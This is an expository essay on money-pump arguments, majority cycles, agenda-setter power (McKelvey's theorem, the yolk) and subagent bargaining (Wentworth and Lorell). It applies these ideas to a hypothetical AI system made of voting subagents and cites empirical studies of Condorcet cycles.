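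Such an agent can use backward induction, working out what it would do at the last offer and then reasoning back to the first. *Money-Pump Arguments* applies this to a pump in which the agent starts with A and can trade A for C, then C for B, and finally B plus a payment for A. The offers stop once the agent refuses one.

- At the last offer, the agent would accept, because it prefers A to B even after the fee.
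- At the second offer, accepting would therefore lead to A minus the fee, and refusing would leave it with C. It prefers C, so it would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C, and refusing leaves it with A. It prefers C, so it accepts.

The agent makes one trade and stops. Its preferences are still cyclic, but it ends up with something it prefers to what it had. If each trade carries a fee, the agent may do even better by refusing the first trade, depending on how it compares the later outcomes.

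Planning protects an agent from being drained of money only if the agent also predicts whether it will keep to its plan. An agent might plan to accept two trades and stop at B, which is a defensible choice from the full set. But once it holds B, it can no longer get A for free. It then compares B only with A minus the fee, and pays the fee to trade B for A.

Rabinowicz found a version of the money pump that works even on an agent who looks ahead. The exploiter makes three offers and repeats an offer if the agent refuses it. At the last stage, the agent will always accept, because it prefers what it is offered and no more offers follow. Knowing this, it should accept at the second stage too. At the first stage, it therefore expects to make two more trades whatever it does. Refusing would take it from A to C to B, while accepting would take it back to A, minus the fees. It prefers A minus the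 fees to B, so it accepts. Refusing an offer only leaves the agent one step behind in the cycle, and it always prefers to be one step further on. Rabinowicz proves that the same reasoning holds for any number of stages, provided that the payments never reverse a preference.

A well-known problem with backward induction is that it requires the agent to trust that it will choose rationally later, even at points it could reach only by first choosing irrationally. Rabinowicz believed his short pump avoided this problem, but Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, shows that it doesn't. After refusing the first offer, the agent already has evidence that it has made a mistake, and it still has to predict its own next choices.

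*Money-Pump Arguments* answers the difficulty by putting the payment first. The agent starts with A and faces up to three choices:

1. It can pay a small fee to keep A, which ends the process.
2. If it refuses to pay, it can switch to B, which also ends the process.
3. If it refuses B, it can switch to C or keep A for free.

At the third choice, the agent would take C over A. Refusing B at the second choice would therefore lead to C, so the agent would take B, which it prefers. At the first choice, it compares A minus the fee with B, and it pays. It could have kept A for free by refusing every offer, but it foresees that it wouldn't. Every choice backward induction recommends here ends the process, so the argument only needs the agent to remain rational, and to trust its own rationality, at points it can reach without a mistake. If a tiny sum never changes the agent's preferences, a longer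 version of the process can make it pay more than a million dollars.

Dougherty's argument does not rely on backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. A seller offers her strawberry in exchange for her vanilla and some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each trade gives her a flavor she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two offers, so she has reason to accept all three without predicting her later choices. If she does, she ends up with a pint of each flavor, as before, and less money.

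Dougherty acknowledges that the argument works only if Jones's preferences between flavors do not depend on what else she holds and her decision about one trade does not influence the others. If accepting the first trade caused her to accept the rest, and refusing it caused her to refuse the rest, she should refuse it.

These pumps concern one agent that predicts its own choices, but a subagent that looked ahead would have to predict the other subagents' votes. Dougherty's version applies most directly to subagents. Suppose a composite runs three projects, one each on plans A, B and C, and every subagent values each project independently of the others. Switching a project from A to C is then worth 1, minus a share of the fee, to each of subagents 2 and 3, whatever happens to the other projects. After the three trades, the composite again has one project on each plan, and each subagent has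 lost *f*. As long as one vote doesn't influence another, looking ahead gives no subagent a reason to change its vote.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another defense, resolute choice. A resolute agent picks a plan with an acceptable outcome and follows it, even when a later offer looks better. Rabinowicz agrees that this would stop the pump if the agent could choose an acceptable outcome from the whole set. He doesn't think rationality requires resolute choice, because it depends on self-control, and a person can decide sensibly at each moment without being able to bind their later self. In a composite, the majority that made the plan might not be the majority that later wanted to break it, so resolve would be an agreement among the subagents.

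### Whether a cyclic rule can be worth its cost

Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that majority rule is open to both money pumps and agenda manipulation. They argue that it may be defensible anyway, because removing a cycle can do more harm than living with it. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that every other way to combine the rankings has some drawback too. Majority rule also gives a group grounds for its choice where drawing lots might be politically or morally unacceptable. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people don't usually call majority rule irrational. They cite Peter Fishburn's 1970 paper *The Irrationality of Transitivity in Social Choice*, which held that demanding transitivity of a group was unreasonable precisely because majority rule cannot guarantee it.

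Some cyclic choices can't be turned into a money pump. Suppose runner A usually beats runner B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A gambler who bets on the likelier winner of each two-way race will choose in a circle. But a gambler who has bet on A in a race against B won't pay to switch the bet to C, because C isn't running. The gambler might pay to change the race itself, but would stop at the race whose favorite has the best chance of winning. A corrupt organizer could still exploit the cycle to help a particular runner by arranging the schedule.

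Majority voting doesn't share this immunity. The value of the gambler's bet depends on which runner is on the other side, but option A is worth 2 to subagent 1 whichever option it replaces, so subagent 1 gains when the composite buys A back. Bar-Hillel and Margalit therefore distinguish group choice from the races. They defend majority rule on the grounds that its merits may outweigh its drawbacks.

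How well that defense suits a composite depends on whose interests the votes are meant to serve. Bar-Hillel and Margalit contrast a benevolent dictator, who wants to give the people what they would have chosen together, with a panel of doctors voting on a treatment for one patient. The dictator has the same reasons to follow the majority as the people would. The doctors are acting for a single person, so perhaps their choices should meet the standards for individual choice. A composite resembles the dictator if its subagents represent different people, but is closer to the panel if it works for a single user. In that second case, fairness among the subagents would be a poor reason to spend the user's money on a series of trades that ends where it began.

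Individuals also face cycles when they compare options in several respects, but they often resolve them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report an informal experiment from 1954 in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, all in the direction that a majority vote among the three qualities would produce. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them by intelligence alone. Unlike a composite that only counts votes, a person can give one quality priority or accept less of one for more of another.

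### Whether a group can be irrational

It may also make no sense to call the composite irrational. Bar-Hillel and Margalit write that societies "can hardly be said to have preferences at all", so the cycle is a property of the voting rule. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, thought that what matters in arguments of this kind is that the victim holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not that the victim might meet a swindler. None of the three subagents holds such contradictory opinions. Subagent 1 dislikes replacing A with C every time it is offered, and the composite accepts every time because the other two outvote subagent 1.

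In 2013 Gustafsson gave an argument that doesn't involve an exploiter. If an agent with cyclic preferences has to choose once from all three options, it will prefer another option to whichever one it picks. Levy replies that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone would prefer when all three are available. He borrows an example from John Broome in which Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Staying at home seems cowardly to him only when the alternative is mountaineering. With all three available, he may happily choose Rome.

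A composite could likewise have a separate procedure for choosing from the full set, such as a lottery. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can make a rational choice from the whole set. He notes that philosophers have often regarded the options in Condorcet's paradox as equally worthy of choice. But such a procedure doesn't protect the composite from a money pump, because the exploiter offers only two options at a time.

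*Group Decision Rules and Group Rationality under Risk* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016) compared the rationality of individuals' choices with that of groups deciding by majority or unanimity. Where discussion had an effect, it always made choices more rational, while the voting procedure alone did so only sometimes. The tasks concerned risky choices, so the results don't show how often groups fall into cycles.

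The round trip leaves all three subagents worse off by their own standards, whether or not the group is irrational, because each prefers A with their money to A without it. It remains open whether rational members would vote for each step. *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* gives one reason for caution. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts all of them. In the paper's example, three rational players each have a random black or white hat, and a bookmaker offers them bets on the colors. The players' degrees of belief suggest that any of them would buy the first bet and at least one would sell the second, which would guarantee the bookmaker a profit of $1. But a rational player whose belief matches the price of the second bet would not volunteer to sell it, whether to maximize their own winnings or the group's.

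## The case that agenda power is limited in practice

McKelvey's theorem sets no limit on how many votes an agenda setter may need to reach a distant outcome. Real groups stop voting after a while, their rules restrict proposals, and they often choose from a short list of options with no majority cycle among them.

In *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (1967), Tullock dismissed the danger of cycles nine years before McKelvey published his proof. Tullock complained that Arrow's theorem, the one in the title, had haunted economics and political science like a phantom.

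McKelvey refuted Tullock's claim that cycles would stay within a small region, but Tullock's impression that groups make fairly stable choices has held up better. Feld and Grofman note that cyclical majorities seem to be very rare in many kinds of real groups, although some may go undetected. Tullock returned to the puzzle in 1981, asking why there was so much stability.

Law & Liberty calls the popular name for McKelvey's result, the "chaos theorem", somewhat misleading, because the theorem shows only that an agenda setter could lead voters to any policy, not that majority decisions will wander at random. In an ordinary legislature, different members can propose policies and amendments, so no one has that much control for long.

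### How far each vote can move a group

Feld and colleagues worked out how much an agenda setter can achieve in a given number of votes. They used the circle from the proof of McKelvey's theorem, which they call the yolk. It is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Its center marks the middle of the voters' ideal points, and its radius, *r*, measures how far the group is from having an unbeaten point.

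Suppose the status quo is at distance *d* from the center of the yolk. A proposal can win only if it is no farther from the status quo than the status quo's mirror image across the median line perpendicular to the move. Every median line passes through the yolk, so this line can be at most *r* beyond the center. The move that ends farthest from the center goes straight through it. The status quo is then at most *d* + *r* from the median line, and its mirror image is the same distance beyond the line, so the mirror image is at most *d* + 2*r* from the center.

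One vote can therefore increase the distance from the center by at most 2*r*, and *k* sincere votes can take the group no farther out than *d* + 2*kr*. In the earlier example, with ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5), the yolk has a radius of about 1.7. The three proposals that left everyone worse off came fairly close to the limit:

| Votes taken | Greatest possible distance from the center | Distance reached in the example |
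|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

An agenda that moves outward this fast has to swing back and forth across the space, each swing wider than the last. In the example, the proposals went from below the triangle to its right and then to its upper left. Anyone watching the sequence would probably notice something odd.

Moving inward is much easier. From any status quo, the agenda setter can reach any point closer to the center in at most two votes, whatever the size of the yolk.

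The proof of the two-vote result uses covering. Option A covers option B if A beats B, beats everything B beats, and at least ties with everything B ties with. Feld and colleagues show that an option can cover only options farther from the center than itself, so a status quo can't cover a target that is closer to the center. If the target doesn't beat the status quo directly, there must be a third option that beats the status quo and loses to the target. The agenda setter can then hold one vote to move from the status quo to the third option and another to move from there to the target.

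The smaller the yolk, the more votes an agenda setter needs to move a group away from the center. Moving a group from the center to a point 10 units away takes at least three votes if the yolk's radius is 1.7, and at least fifty if it is 0.1. McKelvey's theorem applies equally to both groups, since neither has an unbeaten point, but few committees would hold fifty votes on the same question.

### What the yolk means for fees

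These limits apply to steering the group, but a money pump needs only a cycle, and three options close to the center may be enough for one. A short extension of the argument shows that the yolk still limits the fee.

Suppose that each unit of distance from their ideal point costs a voter one unit of money, and that the voters share each fee equally. A voter whose share is *p* will accept a trade only if the new option is more than *p* closer to their ideal point than the old one. Their ideal point must then be more than *p*/2 from the bisector between the two options, on the new option's side. If this is true for a majority of voters, the median line parallel to the bisector is also more than *p*/2 from it, on the same side.

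Now let *p* be at least 2*r*. The median line is then more than *r* beyond the bisector. The center of the yolk is at most *r* from the median line, so it is also on the new option's side of the bisector. Every trade that passes therefore brings the group closer to the center, and the group can never return to where it started. A round trip is possible only if each voter's share is below 2*r* in at least one trade.

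In a large group, the agenda setter can take less from each member but may not earn less in total. If three ideal points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 10, the yolk has a radius of 5, so a constant fee on every trade has to be less than 10 per voter, or 30 in total. With 101 ideal points evenly spaced around the same circle, the fee has to be less than about 0.31 per voter, which is still about 31 in total.

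### Rules that shorten the agenda setter's reach

If the status quo has to enter the voting last, the final winner has to beat it in a direct vote, so the winner can't be more than *d* + 2*r* from the center, however many votes come before. The agenda setter can do no better than to take their favorite among the options that beat the status quo and offer it as a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

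In the three-subagent example, the agenda setter wanted (7, 3), which is about 4.2 units from the center of the yolk. The limit under this rule is 3.7, so the agenda setter could not reach (7, 3). They could instead propose (5.6, 3.55), which would pass with the votes of subagents 2 and 3. That point is 1.5 units from (7, 3), while the status quo was 4.1 units away. The rule would keep the agenda setter from leading the subagents far outside the triangle, but the agenda setter would still get most of what they wanted.

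Announcing the whole agenda in advance also limits the agenda setter's power if the voters know one another's preferences and look ahead, because the outcome can then be at most *d* + 4*r* from the center.

A third kind of rule limits how far each proposal may be from the status quo. Feld and colleagues work out its effect for a yolk with a radius of 1 and a maximum step of 6:

| Distance of the status quo from the center | Greatest distance after one vote | Greatest outward gain |
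|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 10.58 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 30.20 | 0.20 |

At a distance of 2, the rule has no effect, since one vote could add at most 2*r* = 2 anyway. At 30, it removes nine-tenths of the possible gain, because more outward proposals fail when the status quo is farther out. Every proposal within 60 degrees of straight outward loses at a distance of 2, and every proposal within 88 degrees loses at 30. The agenda setter can then gain ground only by jumping across the center, which the rule forbids, or by moving almost sideways.

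The numbers in the table follow from the fact that a step of length *s* can win only if it is no longer than 2*d* cos *θ* + 2*r*, where *θ* is the angle between the step and the direction of the center. By the law of cosines, the squared distance from the center can therefore grow by at most 2*rs* per vote. With *r* = 1 and *s* = 6, the increase is at most 12, so one vote can move a status quo at distance 10 to a distance of at most √(100 + 12) ≈ 10.58.

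The number of votes therefore grows with the square of the distance. Getting from 2 to 30 takes at least 75 votes under this rule and at least 14 without it. Feld and colleagues suspected that in two dimensions a limit on step length would eventually stop outward movement, but did not try to prove it.

A designer could give a composite a rule like this, for example by allowing each new plan to change only a small part of the current one. Inward moves would also take longer, but would still be possible.

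### Why a small group is easier to lead

The protection these limits offer depends on the size of the yolk relative to the spread of the ideal points. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most groups, because it probably shrinks as voters join. With three voters, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside their triangle. With many voters spread in all directions, every line that divides them evenly must pass close to the middle, so a much smaller circle touches all of these lines.

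For an odd number *n* of ideal points spaced evenly around a circle, the radius of the yolk is the radius of the circle times the sine of 90°/*n*. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of votes that the limit *d* + 2*kr* allows for moving from the center to a point twice as far away as the ideal points.

| Number of voters | Radius of the yolk, as a share of the circle's radius | Minimum number of votes |
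|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | 31% | 4 |
| 11 | 14% | 8 |
| 101 | 1.6% | 65 |

The actual number of votes needed may be higher, because the limit depends only on the size of the yolk and ignores the voters' exact positions. Feld and colleagues found that with three voters in an equilateral triangle, reaching even a point slightly closer than this takes at least three votes, though that is still not much of an obstacle.

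A composite of three or five subagents is therefore much more exposed to the agenda setter's power than a legislature with hundreds of members. Adding subagents would not necessarily help. If 99 subagents formed three tight clusters of 33, the median lines would run in almost the same places as with three subagents, and the yolk would be almost as large. This could easily happen if a developer made many copies of three different subagents.

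### How often majorities cycle

Whether an agenda setter can exploit a fixed list of options depends on whether the list contains a cycle. Estimates of the odds usually start by assuming that each voter picks a ranking at random. With three voters and three options, each voter has six possible rankings, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Six of these produce the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the three rankings it needs can go to the three voters in any order. Another six produce the reverse cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 1 in 18.

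The chance increases with the number of voters, but only to about 8.8 percent. It increases much more with the number of options. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, the chance that no option beats all the others was:

| Number of options | Chance of no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

Social choice theorists regard random rankings as close to a worst case for cycles, because real people's preferences have much in common. In simulations that instead place voters and three candidates in a space of positions, the chance of a cycle falls from 5 percent with 100 voters to 0.5 percent with 1,000 and 0.06 percent with 10,000.

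The yolk helps explain the decline. A candidate beats any other that is farther from the yolk's center by more than twice the yolk's radius. When the yolk is tiny, this rule settles nearly every contest, and contests settled by distance from the center can't form a cycle.

Evidence from real votes was inconclusive for a long time. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, collected published studies covering 265 elections and found a majority cycle in 25 of them, or 9.4 percent. That is close to the rate expected if voters ranked the options at random, but researchers are more likely to write about elections with cycles than those without. Van Deemen concluded that the question was still unsettled.

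Large collections of ballots avoid much of this bias and contain few cycles. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found one cycle in a database of 189 elections. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found that 13 of 1,171 elections (about 1.1 percent) had no Condorcet winner, meaning that no option beat all the others. *BallotRank* (2026) reports only two elections without a Condorcet winner among 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. An election can also lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie, so the last two counts may overstate the number of cycles.

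When a political cycle does occur, it may depend on a few votes. In a 2022 election for school director in Oakland, California, Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 votes to 11,322, Hutchinson beat Resnick, and Resnick beat Manigo. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) gives the last result as 12,352 to 11,753. If 25 of the voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had preferred Hutchinson instead, Hutchinson would have beaten both of the others.

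The broadest evidence comes from *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), which used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. More than 424,000 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, then checked which option in each pair the majority ranked higher.

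None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left no Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011. To test how much the results depended on who happened to be surveyed, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from the respondents to each survey. About 74 percent of the new samples for Peru had no cycle, and the cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the responses to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. Four other elections had a Condorcet winner but a cycle among the options below it.

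Barbaro and Kurella suggest that most voters judge parties along one or a few lines of political conflict, which makes their rankings far from random. But the surveys measure opinions about established parties and candidates, and they provide little evidence of how a small committee would handle an unfamiliar list of options.

Condorcet winners appear to be less common in small online polls. The Condorcet Internet Voting Service lets anyone set up a ranked vote, and *BallotRank* found a Condorcet winner in only 73.6 percent of 22,309 polls on it. Ties probably explain some of the rest, since they are common when few people vote. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, looked specifically for cycles in an earlier set of 10,354 nonpolitical polls. He found them in 17 percent of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1 percent of those with at least 100 and 1.2 percent of those with at least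 300.

A composite with a few subagents is closer to the small polls than to a national election. But the rate of cycles among fixed options is a poor guide to the agenda setter's power if the setter can write new options. Suppose the three subagents with ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5) can choose only among those points. Subagents 1 and 2 are each 5.83 from (3, 5) and 6 from each other's ideal points, so both rank (3, 5) second. It therefore beats each of the other two options by two votes to one. A survey of these subagents would find a Condorcet winner and no cycle. Yet an agenda setter who could propose any point in the space could still lead them to any point through a series of majority votes.

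### Cycles among criteria

If each subagent in a composite stands for a criterion, such as cost or safety, the composite's votes resemble the choices of one person who weighs several criteria. In Kenneth May's experiment with imaginary marriage partners, 17 of the 62 students had cyclic preferences.

That is 27 percent, far above the rate in national elections. Guessing would produce a similar rate, because three comparisons with two possible answers each have eight combinations, and two of these are cycles. But guessing would produce cycles in both directions, and all 17 students' cycles went in the same one. The chance of 17 random cycles all going in that direction is less than 1 in 100,000.

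However, May had arranged the criteria to conflict in the way that produces a cycle, so his result doesn't show how often ordinary options would produce one.

### Where committees end up

Laboratory experiments can test what happens when a group has no unbeaten option. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), Fiorina and Plott had committees of five choose a point in a two-dimensional space by majority vote. Each member's payment depended on the point chosen. Members could learn how the others ranked the proposals but could not reveal how much money was at stake for them, which made it harder to strike side deals that would change what people wanted. Only some committees could discuss the proposals, and some played for much higher stakes than others.

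Fiorina and Plott compared the decisions with the predictions of more than a dozen models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The best predictor was the core, the set of unbeaten options. When a core existed, committees tended to finish near it. When there was none, the results were much less scattered than if committees could finish anywhere, which one might have expected from McKelvey's theorem.

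The stakes made a considerable difference, and Fiorina and Plott warned against drawing conclusions about politics from experiments in which subjects had little reason to care. Fairness also mattered. Two members whose ideal points were away from the middle sometimes asked the other three to move the outcome toward them. Subjects often wrongly assumed that everyone's payoffs followed the same pattern. If the three agreed, the two could earn significantly more than the three, even though the outcome was still closer to the three's ideal points. A subagent that only scores proposals would not respond to such an appeal.

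The way a meeting ends can also change its result. In an earlier experiment, Peter Halfpenny and Michael Taylor ended each meeting as soon as a motion had defeated five alternatives. Fiorina and Plott let their committees continue, and in 17 of the 40 meetings in their first series, at least one proposal beat five or more alternatives without becoming the final decision. If the members had behaved the same way under Halfpenny and Taylor's rule, those 17 meetings would have ended differently.

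Whoever decides when to stop therefore has some of an agenda setter's power. Later experimenters let the chair decide when to stop in groups of five with the same ideal points as Fiorina and Plott's. The outcomes were more favorable to the chair, and voting could last more than three times as many rounds as when the group voted to adjourn or stopped after a fixed time.

Most of these committees made only one decision, whereas a composite might vote thousands of times. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reports an experiment, based on two of Fiorina and Plott's preference arrangements, in which committees with fixed preferences decided repeatedly. As the experiment went on, decisions moved away from the core, contrary to the earlier evidence. Again, it made no noticeable difference whether a core existed. Experience may therefore make committees less likely to decide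 near an unbeaten point, although this is a single experiment with human subjects.

All of this is consistent with McKelvey. No single person controlled the proposals in Fiorina and Plott's committees, so the results show how majority voting behaves when members compete to shape the outcome. Feld and colleagues likewise regard the chaos theorems as most relevant where one agenda setter has a monopoly. In other work, McKelvey found that competition generally leads to outcomes near the center.

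### An agenda for a flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tested an agenda setter's power outside the laboratory. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on the size and composition of its aircraft fleet, and they had their own preferences about the result. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) describes how they designed an agenda to lead the club to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

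Levine and Plott followed this up with experiments. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. They did not yet know how wide that range was or exactly why the influence worked.

Their case matters here because an agenda of this kind may not need a cycle. Groups often narrow down a long list of options by answering a series of questions, and the order of the questions can defeat an option that would win every direct contest. Suppose a club with three members has to choose six or seven aircraft, and either basic or long-range models:

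| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Seven basic | Six basic | Seven long-range | Six long-range |
| Member 2 | Seven long-range | Six basic | Seven basic | Six long-range |
| Member 3 | Six basic | Seven basic | Six long-range | Seven long-range |

The option of six basic aircraft is the Condorcet winner. Members 2 and 3 prefer it to seven basic aircraft, members 1 and 3 prefer it to seven long-range aircraft, and all three members prefer it to six long-range aircraft.

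Now suppose each member always votes to keep their favorite remaining fleet available. If the chair asks about the number first, members 1 and 2 vote for seven. Members 1 and 3 then vote for basic models, and the club buys seven basic aircraft. If the chair asks about the type first, members 1 and 3 vote for basic models. Members 2 and 3 then vote for six, and the club buys six basic aircraft, the Condorcet winner.

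A chair who wants seven basic aircraft therefore only has to ask about the number first. The low rate of cycles in elections doesn't prevent this, because the members' preferences contain no cycle that involves the winning fleet. A composite that settles the parts of a plan one at a time would have the same weakness. It could avoid this particular problem by voting on complete plans in pairs, since a Condorcet winner on the list would then win in any order.

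## The case that the subagents would agree to stop the exploitation

A paid trip around a majority cycle leaves every subagent poorer, so they all have a reason to prevent it. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell go further and argue that subagents that want different things have a reason to make agreements with one another until the group acts like a single agent with consistent aims. If that also holds for voting, subagents whose majority votes form a cycle would eventually agree to end it.

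### Giving every subagent a veto

The argument grew out of a 2019 essay in which Wentworth defended treating some systems as committees. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) summarizes his earlier claim that a system can have gaps in its preferences and still be impossible to exploit, and that such a system behaves like a committee in which every subagent has a veto.

Suppose two subagents share a pizza. The first wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the second wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The first would veto trading a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the second would veto the reverse. Both would agree to trade either pizza for one with both toppings.

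The committee doesn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom or mushroom to pepperoni, but it isn't indifferent either. An indifferent agent would swap one for the other if someone added a penny, but this committee would refuse. Decision theorists call preferences with such gaps incomplete.

Nobody can use this committee as a money pump. It accepts a trade only if no subagent loses and at least one gains, so every accepted trade raises the subagents' total utility, where a subagent's utility is a number that measures how much it values an outcome. A series of trades that left the committee with its original pizza after paying fees would lower the total, so the committee would reject at least one of them.

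This protection comes from the unanimity rule, not from having subagents. Three subagents with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B will pay to trade in a circle if they decide by majority. If each had a veto, subagent 1 would block trading A for C, subagent 3 would block trading C for B, and subagent 2 would block trading B for A, even if the trades were free. The composite would keep whichever option it started with. An agenda setter could no longer steer it by ordering the votes, but anyone who chose the starting option would decide the outcome.

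A committee whose members each hold a veto can represent any preferences over a finite list of options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. The committee has one subagent for each complete ranking that respects the system's preferences. All the subagents agree wherever the system has a preference, and at least two disagree wherever it has a gap. For the pizzas, two rankings are enough. Both put plain cheese last and the pizza with both toppings first, but they differ on whether pepperoni or mushroom comes second. A system can therefore behave like a committee with vetoes even if it has no parts that vote.

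### What the vetoes cost

Wentworth and Lorell now reject the earlier essay's conclusion, because a committee with vetoes can pass up gains that all of its members want. In their example, they are choosing a pizza together and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
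| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive several random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can veto a trade. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet the two changes together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

Treating the preference gaps as ties doesn't work here. If mushroom tied with anchovy and anchovy tied with pepperoni, mushroom would also tie with pepperoni, but both subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

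Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over changes from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his over changes from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether David should sign depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they start with mushroom 20 percent of the time, anchovy 60 percent and sausage the other 20 percent. They then get one offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom or pepperoni if they have anchovy. David gains 2 from the change to anchovy but loses 1 from the change to pepperoni. If both men gave up their vetoes, on average David would lose 0.2 (0.2 × 2 − 0.6 × 1) and John would gain 1.

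Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a contract that randomly determines which vetoes the men give up when they sign it. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with a probability of one third, the pair will change from mushroom to anchovy 20 percent of the time and from anchovy to pepperoni 20 percent of the time. They end up with anchovy as often as before, but they have pepperoni in the cases where they would have had mushroom, and each gains 0.2 on average.

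The same method works whenever a group prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option. Adding a preference for the third option over the worse one makes the third option more frequent, and adding a preference for the better one over the third makes it less frequent. Some mixture of the two leaves the third option's frequency unchanged and moves probability from the worse option to the better one. Only preferences without such a gap are stable, because the subagents can't improve on them with another contract. Wentworth and Lorell show that these stable preferences sort the options into ranked groups, with no preference within a group, so numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and hope others will make it rigorous.

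### Avoiding losses and taking gains

Wentworth credits the counterargument to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. The two disagreed about whether capable systems would take every sure gain as reliably as they avoid sure losses.

In a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, one available deal takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. Another takes two mushrooms from Bob and gives Alice three peppers. Alice refuses the first deal, and Bob refuses the second. If they accepted both, Bob would have as many mushrooms as before and Alice would have two extra peppers. She could give one to Bob, and each would be a pepper better off.

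Wentworth concluded from examples like this that groups of agents don't generally behave like single agents. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because sufficiently competent traders would notice the gain and find a way to share it. They might not need a side payment. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the market gets an offer that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, or one that does the reverse. If both agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain almost $500,000.

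Soares's argument changed Wentworth's mind about ideal agents, but less so about existing ones. Competition tends to eliminate systems that others can drain of resources, but it may have much less effect on systems that only miss out on extra gains. Two organs in a body won't start negotiating side deals just because both could benefit. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps.

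The subagents in a voting composite should therefore find it easier to agree to ban paid round trips than to agree on a common utility function. The ban only requires them to stop losing money, while a common utility function requires them to find every possible joint gain and agree on how to divide it.

### What three voting subagents could agree on

Wentworth and Lorell start from subagents with vetoes, so applying their reasoning to majority voting goes beyond their claims. The cycle among A, B and C is one test of that extension. Each subagent again values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its third at 0. The composite starts at A, and each trade leaves every subagent 0.1 worse off.

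| Where the composite stops | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A, without trading | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| At C, after one trade | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| At B, after two trades | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Back at A, after three trades | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Every subagent would rather stay at A for free than pay to return there. If those were the only two options, a ban would pass unanimously. But the subagents would also have to decide where the trading stops. Subagent 1 wants to stay at A, subagent 2 wants to stop at B, and subagent 3 wants to stop at C.

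The subagents can't settle where to stop by majority vote, because the stopping points form the same cycle as the options. Whoever orders the votes on the ban could choose where the composite stops. Postponing the decision doesn't help either. Once the composite holds B, subagents 1 and 3 each gain 0.9 by paying for the last trade, so they would vote against a rule that forbids a return to A.

The argument about pizza toppings can't break the deadlock because it requires two options that all the subagents rank the same way, as John and David do with pepperoni and mushroom. The subagents disagree about how to rank any two of A, B and C, so no contract could move probability from an option they all like less to one they all like more.

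The subagents can agree more easily if they negotiate before they know which option they will start with. If A, B and C are equally likely, each subagent expects a value of 1 from keeping the starting option and 0.7 from a paid round trip. All three would then support a rule to keep the starting option.

A long series of losses could have a similar effect. After enough round trips, every subagent would be worse off than if it had been given its least favorite option at the start. If the subagents expected this, they might accept a lottery with an equal chance of each option, which is worth 1 to each of them. Otherwise, subagent 1 would reject the lottery, since staying at A is worth 2 to it. Wentworth and Lorell describe the choice among possible contracts as a bargaining problem and acknowledge that bargaining could break down.

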